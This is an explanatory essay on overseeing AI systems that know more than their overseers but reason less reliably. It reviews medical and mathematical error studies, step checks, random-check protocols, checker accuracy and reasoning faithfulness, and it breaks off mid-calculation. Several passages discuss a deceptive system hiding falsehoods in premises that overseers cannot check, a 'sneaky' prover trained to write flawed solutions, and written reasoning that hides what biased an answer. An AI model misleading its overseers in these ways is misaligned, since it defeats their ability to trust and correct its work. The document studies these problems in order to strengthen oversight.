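# Overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers but reason less reliably

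## What it means to know more but reason less reliably

A large language model learns from more text than any person could read, so it has more facts available than the people who check its work. It can still draw conclusions that do not follow from those facts, and the people checking can sometimes spot these errors. Researchers treat this combination as a special case of scalable oversight, the problem of finding ways for a weaker overseer to judge or train a more capable system. The overseer is the person or weaker model that decides whether to accept the system's answer.

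In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a language model review the records of 277 patients of the English National Health Service, and a clinician graded its proposals. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and it had no drug handbooks or other references to consult. One patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model correctly recalled that the two drugs interact, but then recommended withholding the methotrexate. A careful reader with no medical training can see that this doesn't follow, because an interaction is a reason to change something but not enough to decide which drug to change, or whether to stop either one before asking the doctor who prescribed it. The clinician objected that stopping methotrexate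 could bring back a serious illness, and that the proper step was to ask a specialist.

Spotting another of the model's errors takes even less medical knowledge. The model correctly noted that severe obesity made a patient's contraceptive pill less effective, but it advised stopping the pill before discussing an alternative, which would have left the patient without contraception in the meantime.

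*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling*, a study of advice for people living with HIV, reports an error of fact by the chatbot Doubao, which told users to leave two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid. The study gives the correct interval as four hours. A reader could not detect the error from the sentence alone, because two hours sounds as reasonable as four.

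### Premises and inferences

Something different goes wrong in each of the two drug interactions. A premise is a factual claim that an argument rests on, such as "methotrexate interacts with this painkiller" or "the interval is two hours". An inference is a step from premises or earlier conclusions to a new conclusion, such as "therefore withhold the methotrexate". The knowledge gap, which is the difference between the facts available to the system and those available to the overseer, mostly affects premises.

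Two sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrate the difference between knowledge and reasoning. One asks which molecule takes up the electrons at the last stage of respiration, the process by which cells draw energy from food. The answer is oxygen. An overseer who does not know this must look it up or take it on trust, because it cannot be worked out from the question. The other is a puzzle. David knows Jack, and Ms. Lin is David's friend. Everyone in the group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms. Lin comes from Shanghai. It follows that David has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai. A reader can confirm this without knowing any of these people, since everything the conclusion depends on is in the puzzle. The inference would be valid even if the premises were false, because validity requires only that the conclusion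 cannot be false if the premises are true.

Ordinary arguments fall short of that ideal because they leave premises out. Normand and colleagues describe a woman prescribed ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, in tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. The model mistook the second prescription for a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet. Her doctor intended the two to add up to 3.75 mg, a dose no single tablet supplies. An overseer can do the sum, but will only think to do it if they know that prescribers combine tablets this way.

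Arguments in technical subjects leave more premises unwritten, and an overseer needs more knowledge to judge each step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to mark 18 physics solutions that AI models had written in numbered steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. An overseer can often judge an inference from the page, but how often depends on the overseer's background.

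### Measuring the difference

*A Definition of AGI* scores two well-known models on knowledge and reasoning separately. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, and adapt psychologists' tests for people. They score ten abilities at up to 10 points each, and a total of 100 represents the cognitive range of a well-educated adult. "General knowledge" covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture. "On-the-spot reasoning" means solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned patterns.

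| Ability (maximum score) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (10) | 8 | 9 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (10) | 0 | 7 |
| of which deduction (2) | 0 | 2 |
| of which induction (4) | 0 | 2 |
| of which understanding other minds (2) | 0 | 2 |
| of which planning (1) | 0 | 1 |
| of which adaptation (1) | 0 | 0 |
| Recall without invented facts (4) | 0 | 0 |

The description of a system that knows a lot but reasons badly fits GPT-4 almost perfectly and GPT-5 much less well. In 2025, GPT-5 still missed half of the marks for induction (discovering a rule from examples) and the mark for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from a run of right-or-wrong feedback).

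Hendrycks and colleagues count as general knowledge only what most educated people have come across, so their scale covers roughly what the overseer already knows. Knowing an obscure drug interaction earns no points, and the real knowledge gap is much wider than the score of 9 suggests. But the last row of the table shows that neither model scored any points for avoiding invented facts. A system may have a fact available and still state a false one, so the overseer shouldn't accept its premises unchecked just because the system knows more.

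*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles, and memory as storing and retrieving information. It proposes testing each ability separately and comparing the system's scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system that knows more than its overseers but reasons less reliably would score near the top of the human range for stored knowledge and lower for reasoning. The score profiles in the paper are so far hypothetical.

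Counts of actual errors give another measure. Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in the reviews of 148 patients. They class 25 of these, or 14%, as factual, for instance the claim that a brand of heart medicine contained an opioid. The other 153 they call failures of contextual reasoning:

- 51 cases of acting with too much confidence on uncertain information
- 49 of applying a standard guideline without adjusting it to the patient
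- 30 of misunderstanding how British healthcare works in practice
- 23 of choosing an unsafe route to a correct goal

The six-to-one ratio somewhat overstates how far reasoning failures outnumber knowledge failures. It counts the group of 30 that includes the ramipril case as reasoning failures, but the researchers attribute that group to a gap in the model's base knowledge. Reclassifying those 30 leaves 123 failures of reasoning and 55 of knowledge, a little over two to one. In addition, a single clinician did the grading and saw the model's output while doing so, and the records contained only coded entries, with no doctors' notes. A human reviewer with the full notes would have had information that the model lacked.

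Smaller studies mostly also find that models are weaker in reasoning than in knowledge. *Comparing clinical decision-making between colposcopists and large language models*, which concerns precancerous changes of the cervix, classified the errors in eight wrong answers from ChatGPT-5 and found four of reasoning and two of knowledge. ChatGPT-5 received the treatment guidelines along with the questions, which presumably prevented some errors of knowledge. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports on models that searched for mistakes in clinical text using retrieved reference material. The material helped GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 most when the correction replaced one fact with another, but both still trailed doctors in the categories that depend on reasoning across several sentences.

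Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware, is an exception. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies limited medical knowledge as the model's main obstacle, ahead of flawed reasoning. That finding rests on 20 questions, but it is a warning that overseers should not assume the asymmetry holds for every model.

### Best performance and reliability in late 2026

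By December 2026 the description no longer fits the best systems in many subjects, since few overseers could claim to reason better than they do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments whose rules the player must work out, so it tests roughly the abilities that GPT-5 lacked. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The same model scored 95.8% on the older ARC-AGI-2. AI has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the best-known open problem in mathematics for a century and a half.

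These results show what a model can do at its best. Reasoning reliability is how often a system's inferences are valid across repeated tries and variants of the same problem. An overseer usually sees one answer to one question, and so depends on the system's reliability rather than its best performance.

To expose the difference between knowledge and reliable reasoning, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026). The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but not the task. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had failed it, and a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original. Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools.

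The ordinary score is the share of correct answers on a single try. For the consistency score, the researchers compute the chance that four tries drawn at random from a question's six are all correct. This is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where c is the number of correct tries and C(m,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from m. They multiply the chances for the four questions in a family, then average the results over all families. A single error can lower this score sharply. Suppose a model answers three questions of a family correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six. Its ordinary score is 23 out of 24, about 96%. Its chance of four correct tries on the fourth question is 5/15, so its consistency score for the family is one third.

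On single tries, the top five models scored 96% to 98%. Their consistency scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Models that are close on one measure can be far apart on the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on consistency. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues trace about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on every try, and the other half to questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On the second kind of question, an overseer can infer little about the next answer from a single good one. The model in the NHS study was also inconsistent. When it reviewed identical records ten times, its scores for a patient spanned, on average, more than half of a scale from 0 to 1.

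How reliably a model reasons also depends on how much it thinks before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% for consistency on mathematical and algorithmic questions at its high setting, but 55.1% at its low setting, which is faster and cheaper. An overseer therefore can't judge how reliable a model's reasoning will be from its name alone.

Both scores on *Humanity's First Exam* count final answers, and a right answer can rest on a bad argument. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics problems from three leading models of early 2026. Of the 154 with a correct answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. In most of these, the model corrected the error before concluding, the error was in a side remark, or the answer did not depend on it. In two solutions the argument itself failed. Part of one question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin rises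 or falls when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The model correctly said that it falls, but attributed this to a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. Two cases in 237 is a low rate, on problems where the same models got more than a third of the answers wrong. It suggests that for strong models the final answer is a fair guide to the argument, but an overseer can use that guide only when they already know the right answer.

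### Where people still reason more reliably

*Humanity's First Exam* also shows that visual tasks still favour people, although these are not what most readers first think of as reasoning. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount of objects. Kelly and colleagues found that the order of difficulty for human volunteers was nearly the reverse of that for models. The volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Only the order is comparable, because the two groups answered different sets of questions, all written to make models fail.

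The test also doesn't establish that people are more consistent. Each volunteer answered a question only once, so there is no human score for repeated tries. The closest figure is that all four volunteers solved 86 of the 136 original questions, but that measures agreement between people, not how consistent any one of them would be. The results don't justify concluding that an average overseer would beat 92% on the same terms.

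The overseer's advantage is narrower in text than in pictures, but some of it remains. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle whose key detail the researchers had altered, or had accepted a false premise in the question. A reader who goes through the question slowly will catch this. Smaller and faster models also slip while carrying out simple procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different answer. Anyone can find this invalid inference by comparing the working with the last line. In the medical studies, overseers also had the advantage in judging what to do first, whom to ask, and when a rule does not suit a particular patient. But these studies tested models from 2025, and progress since then has been fast enough that the results may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

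As of December 2026, small models, large models on low settings, and models working with images still know more than their overseers but reason less reliably. The same is probably true of models making practical decisions that depend on unwritten circumstances. In mathematics, programming and formal logic, the strongest models have largely closed the gap in reasoning, and most overseers in those fields now oversee a system that both knows more and reasons better than they do.

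### Where the question came from

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed studying such systems in 2021, before the ones that now make the work urgent existed. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, had absorbed enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on the internet. By default, however, it continued a text as a random internet user would, whether or not the advice was sound. Cotra suggested that researchers practise on models that already exceed their supervisors in some respect, particularly on tasks where experts could judge the outcome afterwards, an arrangement she called sandwiching. One reader objected that GPT-3's advantage was hardly narrow, since it also knew more than the average person about mechanics, chemistry and politics, and later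 models have supported that objection.

Cotra worried that the model would not use what it knew. A year later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explicitly claimed that it would use its knowledge badly, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people a chat assistant to help with specialised exam questions, expecting it to have knowledge the participants lacked but to be poor at putting that knowledge together, which would leave the participants something to contribute. Most methods for using the knowledge gap rely on this division of labour.

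The phrase "unreliable experts" comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), where it means experts who have access to the truth but may not report it accurately, whether through weak reasoning or deliberately. In the paper's experiments with people, the unreliability was deliberate: the experts had read a story that the judge had not, and half of the time they were assigned to defend a wrong answer. The distinction matters for oversight because a system that reasons badly in good faith has no reason to hide the bad step, whereas one that aims to mislead can be expected to put its falsehoods in the premises, where the overseer is least able to catch them. The overseer may be unable to tell from a single answer which kind of system produced it.

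Researchers have proposed several methods that use an overseer's ability to follow an argument. In a step check, the overseer takes the premises as given and judges one inference at a time. A citation check tests the premises by establishing whether the source given for a claim exists and supports it. In a consultancy, the overseer questions a single system that argues for one answer. An overseer can also ask the same question several times and compare the replies. In a debate, two systems argue against each other before a judge, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's errors. A critic is a system that looks for faults in another system's answer without defending a rival one. Courts, scientific journals and mathematicians have long dealt with the related task of deciding how far to believe people who know more than they do.

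## Checking inferences separately from facts

A step check suits an overseer who can follow an argument but cannot confirm the facts in it. The procedure has four stages:

1. The system writes out its whole argument, not only its answer.
2. The system or a second model lists the premises in one place and divides the rest into single inferences, noting which premises and earlier conclusions each one uses.
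3. The overseer takes the inferences one at a time, treats everything each one rests on as true, and decides whether the conclusion follows.
4. If any inference fails, the overseer returns the answer to the system with the reason. If all of them pass, the premises still need a check of their own, for example against cited sources.

Laid out this way, the advice to withhold methotrexate in the NHS study has three premises: the patient takes methotrexate, the patient also takes an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the two drugs interact. An overseer who accepts these premises can also accept the inferences that the combination carries a risk and that the prescription therefore needs attention. But the overseer must reject the last inference, that the patient should therefore stop the methotrexate.

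An overseer who checks only a step's inference takes for granted the facts and earlier conclusions it relies on, so a step can pass even though it builds on a mistake. Published error rates differ in how they count such steps. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a collection of test problems in science and logic, tests only whether the earliest error is found, since it is hard to say whether a step that uses a wrong conclusion is itself flawed. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step derived from a mistake as incorrect. The choice doesn't affect whether an overseer accepts an answer, because one failed step is enough to send it back.

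*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) automates the procedure for mathematical proofs. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the reasoning between them in ordinary language. The model also records which modules rely on which others. These dependencies must not form a loop, because the argument would then assume what it sets out to prove. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any modules it relies on are correct, and a further stage separates serious errors from typos and harmless ambiguities. The process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

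One example comes from a problem in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution first showed that a certain set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later step used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. Someone reading a long proof may remember the earlier result only roughly and miss the substitution. When the result is written next to the step as a premise, the mismatch is easy to see, even for a reader who has not followed the rest of the proof.

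### A worked example

Suppose an argument has six premises, each true with probability 0.98, and four inferences, each valid with probability 0.85. If all ten are independent, the probability that everything holds is

0.98⁶ × 0.85⁴ = 0.886 × 0.522 = 0.46.

More than half of such arguments contain a fault somewhere, although each part taken alone is probably fine.

Now let a checker judge the four inferences, catching 80% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the valid ones. An inference can pass because it is valid and the checker leaves it alone, which has probability 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.8075. It can also pass because it is invalid and the checker misses it, which has probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. The share of passing inferences that are valid is therefore

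0.8075 / (0.8075 + 0.03) = 0.9642.

The probability that all four inferences in an accepted argument are valid is 0.9642⁴ = 0.864. The check does not test the premises, so the probability that they are all true is still 0.886. The probability that the premises and inferences all hold is therefore 0.886 × 0.864 = 0.77.

However, all four inferences pass in only 49% of cases, so the checker returns about half of the answers, including some good ones. It returns 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of the arguments whose inferences are all valid. A second, independent check of every step makes accepted arguments more trustworthy but also returns more valid ones.

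| Check on the inferences | Arguments accepted | Arguments with four valid inferences sent back | Accepted arguments in which everything holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 46% |
| One check | 49% | 19% | 77% |
| Two independent checks, both must pass | 36% | 34% | 86% |
| Perfect check | 52% | 0% | 89% |

Even a perfect check of the inferences cannot raise the last figure above 89%, the probability that all six premises are true. If each premise were true with probability 0.90, this limit would fall to 53%. With the ordinary checker, the figure for accepted arguments would then be only 46%, the same as with no check in the original example.

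Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a checker that misses an error once will often miss it again. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check proofs and tested it on 94 that it had not seen. In a single pass, it accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of the invalid ones. The researchers then accepted a proof only if the model accepted it in all eight separate passes. If the passes had been independent, only 19% of the valid proofs and practically none of the invalid ones would have survived. Instead, 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15% of the invalid ones survived, because the passes usually repeated the same judgement. A second check by the same model is therefore likely to wrongly reject fewer good arguments than the table shows, but also to catch fewer bad ones.

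### Random checks of a long argument

An overseer may not have time to check every part of a long answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out what an overseer can conclude from checking parts chosen at random. In their running example, a language model writes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser breaks this claim into a complete list of J requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. If the schedule is faulty, at least one requirement fails, so a requirement chosen uniformly at random will be a failing one with probability at least 1/J. The model's arguments cannot change the result of the check, because the organiser compares the session times with fixed records.

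A faulty schedule therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − 1/J. If organisers carry out a check correctly with probability at least c, and in the worst case every botched check lets the fault through, the bound becomes 1 − c/J. Zhang and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check raises the score slightly by dividing it by this bound, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable risk of accepting a false claim.

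This rule works because the score of a false claim does not rise on average. The chance of dropping to zero at least offsets the small gains from passing. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the model adapts its answers, and the organiser may stop as soon as the score is high enough.

If there are 100 requirements, the organiser carries out checks correctly 90% of the time, and the risk of false acceptance is set at 5%, the score must reach 20. Each passed check multiplies the score by only 1/0.991, so the organiser needs 332 of them, compared with 100 checks to go through the whole list once. Random draws take more checks because they repeat items and because the bound has to cover a schedule with only one fault. Following up suspicious answers doesn't count towards the score unless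 the organiser can show that those questions have a known chance of exposing a fault. If only a fifth of the checks are random draws and the rest are follow-ups that don't count, the organiser needs 1,663 checks.

More checks also make it more likely that a true claim is rejected. In every round the model may cite the wrong record, or the organiser may misread the right one, and either mistake can cause a rejection. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a, the method guarantees only a probability of (a × c)ⁿ that a true claim is accepted after n rounds. With a perfect model (a = 1) and an organiser who is right 90% of the time (c = 0.9), the guaranteed probability is 12% after 20 rounds and practically zero after 332.

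Fewer checks are needed when each one has a good chance of catching an error. Zhang and colleagues use a test that Freivalds published in 1977 for whether one table of numbers, C, is the product of two others, A and B. The checker picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by C, separately multiplies it by A and then B, and compares the results. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues set limits of 5% on accepting a false claim and 10% on rejecting a true one, and assume particular error rates for the person checking. Five rounds meet both limits. Four leave the risk of false acceptance at 6.5%, while six or more push the bound on false rejection past 10%. Doing the full multiplication once by hand misses the first limit, at 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation. But when Zhang and colleagues halve the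 assumed mental load of the full multiplication, it meets both limits too.

Nobody has measured those human error rates, and no human took part in the paper's simulations. One language model defended an answer and another challenged it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set covering many academic subjects. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended the answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of right ones, so its approval was of no use to an overseer. Because Haiku did not draw its checks at random or keep a score, the results neither support nor undermine the error bounds.

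The schedule was tractable because somebody other than the system had drawn up a complete list of requirements. Most written arguments also lack such a list. An overseer could pick at random from the steps the system wrote down, but the 1/J guarantee would cover only faults in the written steps.

### Training models on their steps

Overseers can use judgements of individual steps to train a model, as well as to decide whether to accept its answer. Researchers call this kind of training process supervision, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. The best-known test of process supervision is by Lightman and colleagues (2023), summarised in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Lightman's team released 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of the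 test questions, substantially more than a model trained on outcomes.

Pandit and colleagues report that rewarding individual steps during training has since brought only limited gains over rewarding outcomes. They attribute this to the automatic graders, known as process reward models, which estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer rather than whether the step is valid. An invalid step can therefore score well if the solution can still reach the right answer.

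In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" one for flawed solutions, while a verifier learned to tell the two apart. This made the explanations easier to check than training for correct answers alone did, but modestly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that the training helped human raters working under time pressure as well as the verifier. School mathematics is an easy case for human overseers because they already know nearly all the premises. Recchia and colleagues point out that on harder problems, even a helpful prover might come to rely on plausible but unsound arguments.

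### How well checkers find errors

The worked example assumed a checker that catches 80% of invalid steps. Pandit and colleagues provide a way to compare this with real checkers. They had three leading 2025 models solve 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and mathematically trained annotators judged all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The annotation took more than 500 hours, an average of at least 16 minutes per step, even though the annotators had the official solutions.

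Pandit and colleagues then ran 29 automatic checkers on the same steps. Each checker's accuracy on correct and on incorrect steps can be calculated from two kinds of average that they publish. GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the incorrect ones, which fits the researchers' remark that weak checkers pass nearly everything. For GPT-5, the best of the 29, the two rates were about 94% and 79%. The averages do not show which rate is which, but if GPT-5 was also better at accepting correct steps than at catching incorrect ones, it came very close to the imaginary checker. It scored 71% at locating the first error in a solution, compared with 90% at judging whether the solution contained an error.

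Proofs from university mathematics are harder to check. Kong and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training judge 888 proofs written by language models, and asked other models to judge the same proofs and explain their verdicts.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
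| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, but the results still show that a model that is good at writing proofs can be poor at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second to GPT-5.5 at proving undergraduate theorems, yet it accepted more than 60% of the invalid proofs.

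The gap between the last two columns matters when an overseer returns a faulty answer to be fixed, because a rejection for the wrong reason may lead the system to change a sound step and leave the faulty one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds a similar gap in a different set of proofs. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when it also had to explain correct proofs in detail, though the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 0.98 to 0.93.

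Strict checkers have the opposite problem of rejecting sound arguments over minor faults. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for matters such as a conventional omission or an equivalent way of stating something. *LemmaBench* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-5 rejected for one unjustified clause, even though it found that the main argument was correct and that nothing later used the clause. Two other models accepted the proof. Kong and colleagues' experts separate fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones such as slips of notation. Without the same distinction, an overseer who returns every answer with a failed step will send back a great deal of good work.

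There are fewer figures for human checkers. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues collected solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. On medical questions picked mainly because GPT-4 had got them wrong, a clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. The clinician named the same flaw as the reference expert in 34% of cases. Three clinicians voting on single sentences from arguments about surgery caught 90% of the flawed sentences. Checking smaller units may not explain the higher rate, because the questions were also different, three people voted, and the researchers had removed every sentence on which their reference experts disagreed.

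Recchia and colleagues also asked programmers to find faults in explanations of why a piece of code did or did not work. The programmers' account of the fault matched the reference account 60% of the time when the explanation reached the wrong verdict, but 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Experts often disagreed about these explanations, so some of the faults may be debatable. Still, the difference suggests that people often find a bad step by working back from a conclusion they know to be wrong, which an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't do.

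Barkallah and colleagues tested most directly whether stating the premises of each step helps. Their checker, again a language model, worked on 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had already refereed. It found 66% of the referees' errors when it checked module by module and 54% when it read each proof whole. About three quarters of its objections were correct with either method. On the competition problems from *Hard2Verify*, the two methods found about as many wrong steps, but checking by module produced 28% fewer false alarms. Grading each original step in isolation did not work as well, which suggests that the improvement comes from putting the right premises beside each step and not just from dividing the proof. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

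### What a reader of single steps misses

The clearest warning about step checks comes from an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020). They tested factored evaluation, in which each person judges one piece of an argument without seeing the rest. Someone who had read a film review by Roger Ebert wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then argued for the claim with subclaims and supporting quotations. Another reader of the review added quotations that might undermine the argument. Participants who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the support. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

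Without any supporting argument, the participants could not tell true claims from false ones. When they were given arguments averaging about four steps, the best decision rule accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results. When they instead required the median estimate for each step to exceed 75%, accuracy was 55%, barely better than guessing. The choice of rule mattered this much because participants disagreed widely about the same step. Participants also tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above one half.

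Many of the errors came from missing premises. At one setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of these cases the participants had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. According to the review, the reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second reader could not point out this gap because rebuttals could only be quotations, and no sentence in the review stated what the argument had left out.

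Asking the system to state every assumption helps, but it also lets invalid inferences pass the step check, because any inference becomes valid if one adds the premise that its conclusion follows. The methotrexate argument would pass if its list of facts included "when these two drugs interact, methotrexate is the one to stop". The error would then be in a premise, where the overseer knows least. In the worked example, suppose the system turns one of its four inferences into a seventh premise, which is true with probability 0.85. The checker now has three inferences to judge and accepts 59% of arguments instead of 49%, but the probability that every premise and inference in an accepted argument is correct falls from 77% to 67%. An overseer should be wary of premises that read like advice or general rules, and should send them for a factual check first.

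An argument can also fail when each of its steps is valid. It may handle positive and negative numbers correctly but omit zero, or prove something other than what the question asked. In Kong and colleagues' test, 41 of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs involved a mistake of strategy, such as misreading the problem or aiming at the wrong goal. Every inference in such a proof may be valid. For their hardest problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate comparison between the problem and the theorem that the proof claimed to establish. A human overseer can do the same by treating "this answers the question" as one more inference to check.

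It is uncertain how many errors are of this kind. Kong and colleagues argue that checkers struggle with faults that require looking at the whole argument, and note that "reasoning" and "structural" errors account for nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that the models missed. But their reasoning category includes miscalculations and false mathematical statements, which a reader could find in a single step. Structural errors, meaning incomplete arguments and wrong references to earlier steps, account for 22% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted.

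Outside mathematics, most inferences make a conclusion likely but not certain, and the doubt builds up along a chain of them. If each of four steps is 90% likely to hold given the one before, there is only a 66% chance that all four hold and support the conclusion. A person who sees only one step and finds it convincing is right to pass it, so requiring every step to seem probable is not enough. The overseer also has to work out the combined doubt across the whole chain.

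Overseers can't judge some inferences even when every part is visible. Physics annotators, as the previous section described, often disagreed about which step contained the first error. Medical reasoning is also hard to check. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a collection of medical reasoning with nearly 114,000 labels on individual steps, relied on physicians to review all of it. Even experts can't settle every case. The clinicians who assessed the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet each agreed with the official answer only 51% to 59% of the time. A lay overseer forced to choose between "follows" and "does not follow" on such a step is guessing. It is safer to allow "I can't tell" as a verdict and pass those steps to a specialist, as with an unfamiliar fact.

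### The written argument and the model's own reasoning

An argument can pass every check and still not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a user's question hints at the answer they hope for, and the model adopts that answer and then writes an argument for it. If the premises are true and the inferences valid, the conclusion is still true. Zhang and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which describe the process that produced the answer. They cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that biased its answer. Their method doesn't rely on faithfulness, because the overseer checks the claim and its support without seeing inside the model.

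Faithfulness matters more when the argument weighs evidence instead of proving something. A model that reached its conclusion before writing the argument may list only the evidence in favour. Each step can then be reasonable and pass a step check, even though the overseer never sees the evidence against the conclusion. Faithfulness also matters when the overseer wants to predict the model's next answer. If something other than the written arguments produced the model's answers, twenty valid arguments still support their own conclusions, but they give the overseer little reason to trust the next answer.

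*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by changing an important step in the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. If the step is reversed and the answer stays the same, the model was probably relying on something else. Sometimes the problem is visible without an experiment, as when some of the smaller models in *Humanity's First Exam* worked out the correct result in writing and then gave a different answer. But an overseer who suspects that a hint in the question swayed the model can't confirm this by rereading a valid argument, and has to ask the question again without the hint.

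## Checking facts against cited sources

Checking each step of an AI's reasoning doesn't test its premises. If the chatbot Doubao had cited the manufacturer's instructions for its advice on rilpivirine and antacids, readers could have looked up the correct interval between taking the two. A citation can let people who know less pharmacology than the AI check its advice by comparing two numbers.

The gain can be large. Take again the argument with six premises and four inferences, and suppose that each premise is true with probability 0.90. If the overseer checks only the inferences, 46% of the accepted arguments are entirely correct. Now let the overseer also compare each premise with its source, catching 80% of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones. The share of passing premises that are true is

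(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.977.

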